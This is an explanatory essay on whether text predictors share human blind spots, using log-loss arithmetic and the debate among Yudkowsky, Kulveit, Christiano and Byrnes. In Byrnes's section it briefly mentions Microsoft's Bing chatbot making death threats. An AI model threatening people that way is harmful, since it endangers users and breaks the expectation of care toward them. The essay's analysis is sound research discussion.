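# Predictors and imitators: does learning to predict human text mean sharing human blind spots?

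## What a text predictor is trained to do with human errors

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each way a text could continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to write. Language models owe much of their ability to training on text by people, who misspell words, miscalculate and repeat myths. Training a model to predict this text means training it to predict the mistakes as well. The model might end up making the same mistakes itself, or it might only forecast them, as a teacher can forecast which exam question a class will fail. Which of these happens affects what the systems can do and how far people should trust them.

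### How the training works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. In next-token prediction, the model receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token in that vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of the opening "The study found that", after which a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and smaller amounts on thousands of others. The training program then scores the model on the probability it gave to the token the author wrote. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise that probability slightly, and repeats the process across the whole collection of text. A system trained this way is a *predictor*. Because the correct token is already in the text, nobody has to label anything,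 and the quantity of training text can be enormous. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open-source models, reports about 22 trillion tokens for some of them.

Nobody labels the text as true or false during training. Where the author wrote something false, the false words count as the correct prediction when the model is scored.

This first stage, pre-training, produces a *base model*, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main methods as further training on example responses, rewards based on human ratings, and rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. It also finds that since early 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training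 and from extra computation when the model is used. Although most users never use a base model, it is the place to start with human errors because it has been trained only to predict text.

To generate text from a model's probabilities, software picks a token, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called *temperature* adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a lower one raises the probabilities of the leading tokens at the expense of the rest, and a higher one shrinks the differences. These choices do not affect the pre-training score, which depends only on the probability the model assigned to each token the author wrote.

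### The price of a true answer

The score, called *log loss*, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss has no upper limit as the probability approaches zero, so a confident wrong prediction produces a very large loss.

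Now take a question that people tend to get wrong. Is Reno, Nevada, east or west of Los Angeles? It lies some 86 miles to the west, but most of Nevada is east of most of California, and people often answer "east". Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate a point about crowds by supposing that 70% of people make this error and 30% know better. Borrow that split, and imagine a training text in which the question appears many times, each time with one writer's one-word answer. The expected loss is then

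−0.7 × ln(probability of "east") − 0.3 × ln(probability of "west").

A model that puts 0.99 on the truth has an average loss of about 3.23 nats. The writers who err contribute 0.7 × 4.61 of this, and the others contribute almost nothing. Other choices give the following losses.

| Probability of "east" (wrong) | Probability of "west" (right) | Expected loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |
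| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The nearly truthful model scores far worse than a coin toss. A model nearly certain of the error also scores badly, and the model that matches the writers at 0.7 scores best. Matching the writers is best for any split, because log loss corresponds to what statisticians call a strictly proper scoring rule. As *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) explains, only the true distribution of the text achieves the best expected score under such a rule. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) includes a related identity, which splits the loss into entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence. Entropy is the unpredictability of the text that remains even for a perfect predictor, and the divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. For Reno, the entropy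 is 0.61 nats, and the truthful model's divergence adds another 2.62.

Training therefore pushes the output towards the error regardless of what the model represents internally, because the formula contains only the writers' frequencies and the model's output probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this as "garbage in, garbage out", because large collections of text contain many factual errors and base models may replicate them.

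The 70% is an average over all writers, though, and a model usually has more to go on than the question alone. Suppose that three quarters of the answers come from casual chat, where 90% of writers say "east", and one quarter from geography pages, where only 10% do. The overall share is still 70%. A model that can tell the two sources apart, and gives "east" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, reduces its expected loss from 0.61 to 0.33. So log loss also rewards inferring who is writing, and on a geography page it rewards giving the true answer a high probability.

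Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that real text has some of this structure, with false statements tending to appear together. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This measure is loose, since an article can mention an event in order to deny that it happened. They make a firmer mathematical point that where true and false statements cluster, a model can lower its loss by tracking which cluster it is in. But "true" in their toy model means the answer that is frequent in the training data, and on the supposed split, that answer for Reno is "east".

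### Slips, shared errors and blind spots

Whether people make the same mistake matters more here than how many of them make one. When people multiply 17 by 24 by hand, some forget to carry and others misread a digit. Suppose 70% of them get it wrong, as with Reno, but their answers are spread evenly over fifty wrong numbers. Each wrong number then has a share of 1.4%, while the right one, 408, has 30%. The best-scoring prediction ranks 408 first by a wide margin, and greedy decoding outputs it. Errors that scatter like this are *random errors*, though in practice a few wrong numbers will be more common than others. The Reno answer is a *systematic error*, one that many people make in the same way, so the best-scoring prediction ranks the wrong answer first.

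A *blind spot* is a systematic error that the people who make it don't notice. Whether anyone else noticed makes a large difference to a model. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports that most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania said yes. By McCoy's account in RetailWire, only a third of a group of MIT students got it right, so the 70% in the Reno example is realistic. The capital is Harrisburg, as any atlas shows. This is a *corrected blind spot*, meaning that some writers have it and others in the same training text point it out. The training text therefore contains the material for the right answer, even if the wrong one is more common.

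A *universal blind spot* is an error that no writer in the training text points out. Present-day examples are hard to find because pointing one out in print would end it, but past ones are easier to identify. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. A cook in the 1920s could believe that hydrogenated vegetable shortening was a wholesome fat, and the evidence that its trans fats harm the heart came decades later. Text that really stopped in 1930 would contain that belief but not its correction, and a model trained on it could get past the belief only by inferring something from the rest of the text. (Some later text did get through talkie's filter, and the model can produce details about the United Nations.) The same belief is a corrected blind spot for a model trained on today's web, since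 the label depends on the training text as well as the error.

### Three questions that tend to run together

The question of whether a language model "gets Reno wrong" could be about its training objective, the mechanism inside the network, or its output. People arguing about human errors in language models often switch between these.

What the objective rewards is a matter of arithmetic, and the table above answers it for the bare question: 0.7 on "east".

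The mechanism the network learns is much less clear, because the objective determines how predictions are scored but not how the network makes them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. The essay's example from AI is the line break, which is a token like any other. When researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude predicts where a line will end, they found that the network represents quantities such as its place in the line along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. That method would be hard to guess from the objective of next-token prediction. The objective alone also doesn't establish whether a network holds an accurate map of the American West or only word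 statistics.

The text a model produces also depends on how it is sampled. A base model that matches the writers perfectly on Reno writes "east" 70% of the time at temperature 1. For research tasks that need consistent answers, Barolo's rule of thumb is a temperature between 0.3 and 0.7. The model would write "east" 77% of the time at 0.7, about 94% of the time at 0.3, and every time with greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the output wrong more often than the writers were, without changing the network.

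Post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai and colleagues note, so an assistant may write "west" where its base model wrote "east". It also disturbs the model's probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models of many sizes on question-answering and found nearly all the base models well calibrated when they answered directly, without written reasoning, but post-training could break this calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, but a standard measure of calibration error rose by 13.1%. An assistant's stated or measured confidence is therefore a poor guide to what its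 base model learned. Even a model that is well calibrated over thousands of questions can favour a popular wrong answer, because it can match exactly how often writers give that answer.

### What could lie behind a wrong answer

Suppose, then, that a base model completes the sentence about Reno with "east". At least three quite different things could be going on.

The model could be making the error itself. Its computation would follow roughly the same steps as a person's: Reno is in Nevada, Los Angeles is in California, Nevada is east of California, so Reno is east of Los Angeles. The network would not represent a better answer anywhere. A system that produces human-like text by going through human-like steps, errors included, is an *imitator*.

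Or the model could predict the error without representing the truth. A polling firm that had never seen a map could learn from old surveys that 70% of people say "east", and forecast the next survey very well. It would not be making a mistake in geography, because it would have no beliefs about where anything is.

The remaining possibility is that the model predicts the error while representing the truth. The network would contain enough information to place Reno to the west, as well as something about how people reason from the positions of the two states. Its output would favour "east" because the next words belong to a person who will probably reason that way. People routinely know the right answer while predicting that others will give the wrong one. In the Philadelphia experiment, those who correctly answered "no" expected most others to disagree with them, while those who answered "yes"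 expected almost everyone to agree. Prelec and colleagues used this asymmetry to build a method that picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Across 490 questions, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

All three models could assign a probability of 0.7 to "east" on the Reno question, have the same loss of 0.61 nats and produce the same text. To tell them apart, someone has to change the conditions, for instance by asking for the two cities' longitudes, or look inside the network. People disagree over which of the three describes language models, and a single network could well work one way for Reno and another for Philadelphia.

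## The case that a predictor stands outside the writer's errors

The best-known argument that a text predictor need not share the errors it predicts comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years. He made it in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, published in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. "GPT" stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky uses the term for language models that learn by predicting text.

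The essay is short and consists mostly of examples. In the discussion under it, Yudkowsky stated the claim he was answering: a model that learns to imitate human text can't become smarter than that text, because imitating people never requires abilities that people lack. The claim has lasted, and a newsletter article from mid-2026, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, tries to refute it again. Its author admits to having been confused about the point for a long time.

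### Writing something down and predicting it

Yudkowsky supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 3127, 53, 59. Whoever made the list picked two primes and multiplied them, but a predictor reads from left to right, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes. If the primes are drawn at random from the 21 with two digits, a model that ignores the product loses about 3.04 nats on the first prime. A model that can factor the product only has to guess which prime comes first, and loses at most 0.69 nats. With primes over 300 digits long, multiplying is still trivial for a computer, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the product on ordinary machines, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage it either. The example shows only that predicting a line can take more ability than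 writing it.

His other example uses a hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of fixed length. The string is quick to compute, but with a good function, recovering the text from it is practically impossible. A page of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it, is therefore easy to write and extremely hard to predict. Someone who only had to produce a realistic page could choose a phrase, compute its hash and write the hash first. A realistic guess is not enough for a predictor, because log loss depends on the probability it gave to the phrase actually on the page. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader made the same distinction by saying that a simulated coin only has to land heads half the time, but this doesn't help predict an actual toss.

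Another commenter worked out what a model would generate after training on such pages. If the model can't reverse the hashes, its best policy is to predict each character of the hash from its usual frequency, then predict the phrase as if it were unrelated to the hash. When generating a new page, it would produce a meaningless hash and a phrase that doesn't match. A well-trained predictor would therefore make an error that nobody compiling the list would make.

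A lot of text reports what the writer found out by looking. Yudkowsky gives the examples of news stories about events that perhaps no human could have foreseen and the results sections of scientific papers. He cites Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expanded on this in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe a medical report on a patient who develops confusion and tremors on the third day in hospital. The next sentence of the report gives the patient's blood ammonia level. The doctor copied it from a test result, but a model has to infer it from the rest of the case. Suppose the model puts 70% on "elevated" and 20% on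 "normal", and the actual word is "normal". The loss is 1.61 nats, compared with 0.36 if the word had been "elevated", and training slightly weakens whatever in the network made "elevated" more likely.

In AGI Friday's version, which credits Yudkowsky and Soares with the idea, the doctors don't understand the disease at all. They record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". Predicting many such cases accurately would take something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had. The example shows how a collection of text could contain the evidence against a belief that every writer shares, even though no writer had put that evidence together. Learning to predict the text helps only where someone recorded the evidence, so it wouldn't correct the 1920s cook's belief about vegetable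 shortening.

Writers also do much work that doesn't appear in the text. People revise a text for hours or days, but a model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky estimated at perhaps 200 serial steps for GPT-4. A person might spend an hour writing a rap battle that the training objective rewards a model for predicting on the fly. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated. As several commenters pointed out, some people do improvise raps, and a model in training makes a new pass for every token, with the author's finished text up to that point as input. The supplement *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?* gives a better example of hidden work. A student asks a physics professor a question, the professor thinks in silence, and the transcript contains only the answer. To reliably predict a novel answer, a model would have to reason about physics at least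 as well as the professor.

### The made-up words and the actress

The remaining examples concern the writer's mind more than the world. A person asked to make up some random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps reads everything the speaker has posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. He says that GPTs were not at this level. If "mongo" were a single entry in a vocabulary of 100,000, a uniform guess would have a loss of 11.5 nats, and the 20% guess would have a loss of 1.61. The speaker's task was easy because anything a person makes up counts as human output, but the predictor has to work out who is speaking and what that person tends to invent.

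Yudkowsky uses this to argue against the idea that the network is mainly a machine that can turn into any human being, with a simpler component that selects which one. He thinks selection is the harder part, since identifying the speaker in such detail looks more difficult than saying "mongo" once you are that speaker. He adds that nobody predicts how a flint handaxe will chip by first acquiring the ability to be any handaxe and then picking the right one.

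To explain errors, he gives the example of an actress who knows you well enough to predict which mistakes you will make. If she played you on stage, her performance would include those mistakes, but an accurate performance wouldn't show that she is as error-prone as you are. He says GPTs learn to "predict" human error rather than imitate it.

In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the actress the harder job of learning to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. Getting drunk herself would make her worse at it, because she might lose track of whether she was predicting drunk Alice or drunk Carol. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would move it away from drunkenness. Similarly, if a network's own processing became disordered whenever it predicted someone on psychedelic drugs, it might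 expect an English speaker to switch to Chinese, and training would correct that.

This is a good argument about drunkenness, which impairs everything at once, but a single false belief does much less damage. A network that placed Reno east of Los Angeles could still track Alice and Carol perfectly well, and would predict worse only on the few pages that depend on Reno's true position. Training therefore pushes much less strongly against the errors people make about Reno or Philadelphia than against a general impairment like drunkenness.

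### What the examples support

Readers have drawn at least three conclusions from these examples, which support some better than others: that the training objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, that the thinking a network learns is unlikely to be human-like, and that a good predictor identifies people's errors as errors.

| Example | What the writer does | What the predictor has to do | What it supports |
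|---|---|---|---|
| Prime products and hashes | Multiplies or scrambles | Undoes the operation | Reward beyond human ability |
| Results, news and case notes | Records what happened | Infers it beforehand | Reward beyond human ability |
| Polished text | Revises for hours | Predicts each token in one pass | Reward beyond human ability, and perhaps unfamiliar methods |
| Made-up words | Says anything at all | Infers the speaker's habits | Thinking unlike the speaker's |
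| The actress | Makes the error | Predicts and performs it | Errors in the output need not be errors in the thinking |

Training rewards a model for predicting text better than any human could. A model that only matched the best human would still lower its loss by making better guesses about hashes, test results and news stories. The argument that a model can't surpass humans because it learns from human text therefore fails, as even Yudkowsky's most persistent critic in the comments agreed.

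The critic disputed the stronger wording that the GPT task is, as a "naked mathematical truth", harder than being an actual human. Astral Codex Ten describes the theory of predictive coding, in which the brain organises itself by constantly trying to predict the next piece of sense data, much as a language model predicts the next token. Nobody predicts their own visual field perfectly, so that task is not capped at human ability either. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human "is not enough to solve GPT's task". In a later exchange under the essay, a defender pointed out that the same is true of practically any task, including chess and computing the digits of pi, and a one-line reply confirmed that this was the intended reading, which makes the claim true but less dramatic than it sounded.

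The argument also doesn't show what any model will learn. The critic offered readers a million dollars to prove P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, within five minutes, and asked whether the offer had made them smarter. Another commenter doubted that training would use much of a network's capacity on very hard sequences while so many easier ones remained to be learned. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this limit. They say they don't know whether language models will get as far as automating science, and claim only that training on human text is no fundamental barrier.

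Their supporting evidence from games needs some care. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, learned from human games and from playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, passed the top human players after three days of training without any human games. Both programs were rewarded for winning, whereas a text predictor is rewarded for matching the author, whether or not the author was right. AGI Friday points to a question about how many faces each half of a cube has after a cut. An old Llama model answered three, and current models answer correctly. But current assistants have had a great deal of post-training, so this improvement can't show how much came from prediction.

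### Would the thinking be human-like?

Yudkowsky argues that because the training task is both different from being human and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs thought as humans do. His prime number example doesn't support this inference, since a person given a large product would also try to factor it, and a network might learn to do so in the same way. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made the general point that the task's being different matters more than its being harder when the issue is whether GPTs think differently from humans.

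The supplement gives a better reason, based on how people predict one another. They do it partly by putting themselves in the other person's place. To guess what an angry Alice will do, someone can let part of themselves be angry and see what they feel like doing. This works because human brains share a basic structure. A network starts training without that structure, so it would have to build it before it could predict anger by becoming angry. Yudkowsky and Soares add that complicated prediction often means keeping several possibilities open at once, which doesn't look much like running through one person's thoughts in detail. Even where a detailed simulation is the best method, they say, it doesn't usually turn the predictor into the thing simulated.

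Other defenders soon applied the reasoning to errors that look human. A person can work out in their head what a short Python program will print without going through the machine instructions that a computer would execute. Two systems can also reach the same wrong answer by different routes. So when a language model makes a mistake that a hurried person might make, the resemblance is only weak evidence that the model made it in the same way.

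There is some evidence that language models resemble human brains. One commenter noted in 2023 that several research papers had found correlations between the models' internal representations and electrode recordings from human brains, but thought it would take decades more work to settle how far the likeness went. However, the line-break mechanism in Claude, with its rotating spirals, doesn't resemble anything a person consciously does at the end of a line.

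Models can also fail in ways that their sources don't. In dxu and habryka's *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”* (2024), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, habryka points out that human writers have learned from the consequences of whole trains of thought and avoid the ones that go wrong. A model that learned only to predict their words may go wrong at the same point every time.

It is therefore reasonable to expect that networks generally use unfamiliar methods. But we can't infer from this how a network handles any one question. It could use a very strange method for line breaks and a very human one for Reno.

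### Would the model know the errors as errors?

Only the actress analogy is relevant here, and it supports less than readers often think. Her performance shows that a system can produce errors without being error-prone, so wrong output doesn't prove wrong thinking. But it doesn't follow that a system that predicts errors well must know better. The analogy assumes this knowledge, because the actress is a sober adult with a mind of her own before she studies anyone. The polling firm that has never seen a map also predicts people's answer about Reno, without knowing the correct one.

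In a dialogue with habryka, dxu suggests that a model would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched human output. Habryka agrees that the model would develop many superhuman capabilities, and lists memorised facts, next-token prediction and speed at writing code. A model could have all of these and still not detect that a popular belief is false.

When some writers have corrected a blind spot, training on log loss gives a model part of what the analogy assumes. To predict both casual chat and geography pages, the model has to keep "east" available for the chat and "west" for the geography pages, but it doesn't need to mark either answer as true. When all writers share a blind spot, there is no second group to predict, so the correct answer has to be inferred, as with the bat farmers.

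The physics professor example also fits poorly with the actress example. If predicting the professor's correct answer takes reasoning as good as the professor's, then predicting a subtle mistake might take the same reasoning, including the mistake.

### The task and the trained network

In LessWrong's review of 2023 posts, one user accused Yudkowsky's essay of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim, stated in the title, is that GPTs *are* predictors and not imitators. The modest one is that they are trained on a prediction task. Yudkowsky's examples all describe that task, and how training scores a network doesn't establish what the network does inside. Another reviewer thought the conclusion was correct but the argument for it was invalid.

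A defender replied that the essay was about the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and that critics had misread it as an abstract comparison of two tasks. For a model of roughly human ability, the defender argued, the gradient on hashes or test results still points towards better inference. The critic from the original discussion answered that nobody had disputed this broad claim, and that the disagreement was only about whether a harder task implies a different kind of thinking.

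The defence establishes the claim about reward but doesn't prove the claim in the title, because many internal changes can lower the same loss. In the Reno example, a network can improve by learning a map and a theory of how people misuse it, or by learning that "east" appears in chat and "west" in reference pages. Training moves the network towards whichever is easier to reach from its current weights, and critics argue that for a systematic error, the easiest thing to learn is often the faulty reasoning.

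The essay's closing sentence also rejects the word "simulator", which the pseudonymous writer janus had popularised for GPTs. Janus replied in the comments that predictors with a sampling loop are simulators. The two descriptions are compatible if "predictor" refers to the network that assigns probabilities and "simulator" to the process of repeatedly drawing tokens from it. Neither term describes how the network arrives at the probabilities.

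Post-training complicates the title further. The reviewer who made the motte-and-bailey charge added that by 2024 the abilities of a pure text predictor had become academic. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that the outputs of modern models are no longer pure predictions. ChatGPT might predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word but give another punchline, because its later training discouraged swearing. Its output would then differ from its prediction, as it would for a model that predicted people would say "east" and answered "west".

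## The case that predicting an error means reproducing the thinking behind it

Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), was Yudkowsky's most persistent critic in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Kulveit objected that the essay describes what an ideal predictor would do, whereas a real network has a fixed number of weights and layers and learns from a finite amount of text. Brains have limits too, so both face what Kulveit called a problem of cognitive economy, which is how to allocate limited computation to improve predictions as much as possible.

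Kulveit argued that a predictor with limited resources would often waste effort by learning a person's mistakes from the outside, as an actress might. He thought random errors were about as predictable as lottery numbers, but wrote that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it. A network that did this would go through the same faulty steps as the person and reach the same wrong answer.

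Kulveit described this as a tendency, and said that differences in limits and architecture could push a network either towards human-like thinking or towards predicting human output in a very inhuman way. So the argument depends on which method is simplest, and that varies from one error to another.

### Where the capacity goes

In the multiplication example, 70% of answers are wrong and scatter evenly over fifty numbers. The lowest possible loss is then about 3.35 nats per answer, and a bigger network can't improve on it unless the text contains a hint of which slip is coming. If all the wrong answers came from one faulty rule instead, a network that learned the rule could cut the loss by 2.74 nats, to 0.61.

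The network may not learn the rule behind a rare error, however regular the error is, because other things it could learn may lower the average loss more. For example, reducing the loss by 2.74 nats on one token in a million lowers the average less than reducing it by 0.01 nats on one token in a thousand.

Kulveit used the same reasoning against the example of the made-up words. A mind that could give "mongo" a probability of 20% would need such abundant data and computation that he considered it a philosophical thought experiment. A mind with ordinary limits would put little effort into predicting text that is presented as random.

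### A slip that is cheaper to repeat

The correct way to work out 52 − 38 is to borrow ten from the 50, take 8 from 12 to get 4, then take 3 from the remaining 4 to get 1, which gives 14. A common mistake among children is to take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 2 and 6, so the child writes 26.

A network could predict the 26 by memorising wrong answers, but 1,620 pairs of two-digit numbers require borrowing, and memorising those wouldn't help with three-digit numbers. It could also predict the slip without making it, by working out the correct answer and adjusting it. For two-digit numbers, the slip always adds twice the gap between the units digits. Here the gap is 6, so the correct answer, 14, becomes 14 + 12 = 26. Or the network could do what the child does and subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

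Copying the child takes the least computation of these, because it skips the borrowing in correct subtraction. The outside model takes every step of correct subtraction and then makes an adjustment that is useful for almost nothing else. The network needs column-by-column subtraction anyway, to predict the children who get their sums right.

The best reason to take Kulveit's argument seriously is that a lot of faulty reasoning consists of sound steps with one left out or misapplied. A network that has learned the sound steps needs to learn little more to reproduce the error. The Reno error may work this way too. Someone who compares the states instead of the cities will also tend to think, wrongly, that Toronto is north of Seattle, because most of Canada is north of most of the United States. A network that learned this shortcut could predict many similar mistakes, including some that never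 appeared in its training text.

Representing 26 as wrong doesn't help a network predict the child's own answers. It does help if a teacher has marked the exercise, because predicting a cross with "14" written beside it requires doing the subtraction correctly.

Emulation can also be the harder way to predict an error. People type "teh" because one finger lands before another. To emulate that cause, a network would need some model of hands and a keyboard. It can much more easily learn that "teh" sometimes appears in place of "the". Counting how often such an error occurs is enough to predict it, as counting was enough for the polling firm that had never seen a map.

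### Copying the steps as well as the conclusion

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings, also replied to Yudkowsky's essay. He agreed that it is best to think of GPT as a predictor and to expect it to think in ways very unlike humans. But he pointed out that the loss function leaves open whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to" predict what a person would say or "via" that prediction.

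A model thinks in order to predict if it works something out internally and sets its probabilities accordingly. It thinks via prediction if it does the useful work in the text it generates, by predicting the next step a person would write, adding it to the passage, and predicting the step after that. According to Christiano, this works because the steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead people there.

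His test compares two ways of forecasting a news story. Suppose a city council is about to vote on a tram line. Someone could ask the model to predict the result directly, or to predict the reasoning of a person who notes that the council has nine members, that four have promised to vote yes, and that two who opposed the last scheme now face an election. If the reasoned forecasts prove more accurate over many such stories, a significant part of the model's ability comes from predicting human thought, because the direct forecasts started from the same facts and the same network but lacked the human steps.

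Christiano expected direct forecasting and imitating human steps to each do better in some ways. Direct forecasts can use a great deal of tacit knowledge about news stories that no human analyst has, but he thought that having models imitate human steps was the most useful way to apply them to most economically relevant tasks. Kulveit guessed that GPT-4 had found some of its clever methods independently, because they helped it predict, and had picked up others because they were implicit in what people wrote.

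The test would need a control, because a network that writes 200 words of reasoning also gets 200 or more extra passes in which to compute, so it might improve even if the human content of the steps contributed nothing. The control could be the same amount of irrelevant text placed before the direct forecast. The test would ideally use a base model, because post-training has rewarded many current assistants for written reasoning that reaches the right answer.

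If a model gets useful reasoning steps by predicting people, it can get faulty ones the same way. Suppose a base model gives the right longitudes for Reno and Los Angeles when asked for them directly. When predicting how a person would reason about the two cities, it might write that Nevada is east of California and wrongly conclude that Reno is east of Los Angeles. The written reasoning would then have made its answer worse, in a recognisably human way. This would show that the error came through the copied steps, but an actress playing the same person would say the same lines, so it wouldn't show what the network represents while it writes them.

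Christiano expected copying human reasoning to become less useful as models approach the best possible prediction. An ideal predictor that had read the opening of the story would already have drawn every conclusion an analyst could draw from it. Writing out the analyst's steps would give it only a tiny amount of extra computation, so it would have no use for copying them. But he also expected AI to transform the world well before reaching that limit, so the question has to be settled by experiment for any model that people are likely to use.

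### Prediction that becomes behaviour

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future brain-like AI, gives a different reason for calling language models imitators. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that pre-training turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in a passage is "a", training makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context.

A base model copies people without any motive to do so, because its prediction is also its output. Byrnes thinks people underrate how strange this is. When you listen to someone, your brain predicts sounds, but when you speak, it sends commands to your larynx and mouth, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. People copy one another because something motivates them to. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

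In a footnote, Byrnes uses this point to argue against the actress analogy. He thinks Yudkowsky has in mind human prediction, in which a person expects something and then separately decides what to do about it. A base model has no such later stage, so it can't predict a mistake and then choose whether to perform it, as an actress can.

This is a good objection to the idea of someone behind the mask with her own purposes. It is weaker against the idea that a network can predict an error while representing the truth, since that depends on how the network arrives at its probabilities, not on how they are then used. A network with an accurate map could still assign "east" a probability of 0.7 without anyone deciding to say it. Byrnes readily accepted a reader's suggestion that models might compute their outputs differently from humans. His claim was that the outputs follow the human distribution.

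Byrnes defines imitative learning more fully in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. In imitative learning, a system learns to predict what a skilled human would do in many different situations, and then does that. He contrasts this with consequentialism, searching for whatever actions will bring about a desired result. He counts only pre-training as imitative learning, but credits it with almost all of what language models can do.

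In the earlier essay, he puts pre-training's share at 99% and illustrates it with guessed figures for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pre-training raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI ratings raises it to 1%, and rewards for checkable answers raise it to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten, so his figures give 95%.

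The exact share doesn't mean much, because it depends on how unlikely the proof was to begin with. Most of those 47 powers of ten probably come from learning to write mathematical English at all. The rise from 0.1% to 30% is small on this scale, but it turns a model that almost never finds the proof into one that often does. Correcting the Reno error would take even less, since raising the probability of "west" from 30% to 99% is an improvement of about half a power of ten. A model could therefore get nearly all its ability from imitation and still lose a particular human error in post-training.

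Byrnes himself warns that his rule of thumb might stop holding if training on checkable answers grows enough. He adds that models may generalise in ways people wouldn't, citing the death threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and that much of the training text is fiction or raw data, which is a poor record of how people behave.

In the discussion under the 2026 essay, Byrnes imagines a model that learns from the diaries of a thousand people who each spend a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He says the model would learn category theory, along with all the common misconceptions beginners have about it. To predict the diaries well, it would have to keep track of how far each student had got, because an entry from the first week is more likely to contain a misconception than one from the fourth. An imitator in Byrnes's sense can therefore also have an outside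 model of the beginners' errors, provided some students find those errors and write about them.

### When the writers make different mistakes

In the subtraction example, copying was easy partly because every wrong answer came from the same slip. Children in a real class make different mistakes. For example, half might borrow correctly, 30% might take the smaller digit from the larger, and 20% might borrow but forget to reduce the tens column.

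| What the child does | Share of the class | 52 − 38 | 52 − 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows correctly | 50% | 14 | 15 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 30% | 26 | 25 |
| Borrows but leaves the tens unchanged | 20% | 24 | 25 |

A network that reproduced only the most common error would predict badly. If it put 98% on 26 for the first problem and 1% on each of the other answers, its average loss would be 3.23 nats. Matching the shares in the class would reduce this to 1.03. If each child uses the same method throughout, the network can do much better on later problems, because one answer to a problem like 52 − 38 identifies the method. Over twenty such problems, the total loss per child would be about 20.6 nats for a network that kept predicting the class shares, but only 1.03 for one that identified the method from the first answer.

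A network that emulated every kind of child separately would soon need a lot of capacity, because children can combine several bad habits. Ten habits that vary independently make 1,024 kinds of child. The network would need less capacity for one subtraction procedure with ten switches, which it could set from the child's answers so far. One of the settings would be correct subtraction. The network would still run a faulty procedure to predict a faulty answer, but the correct one would remain available, as an outside model requires.

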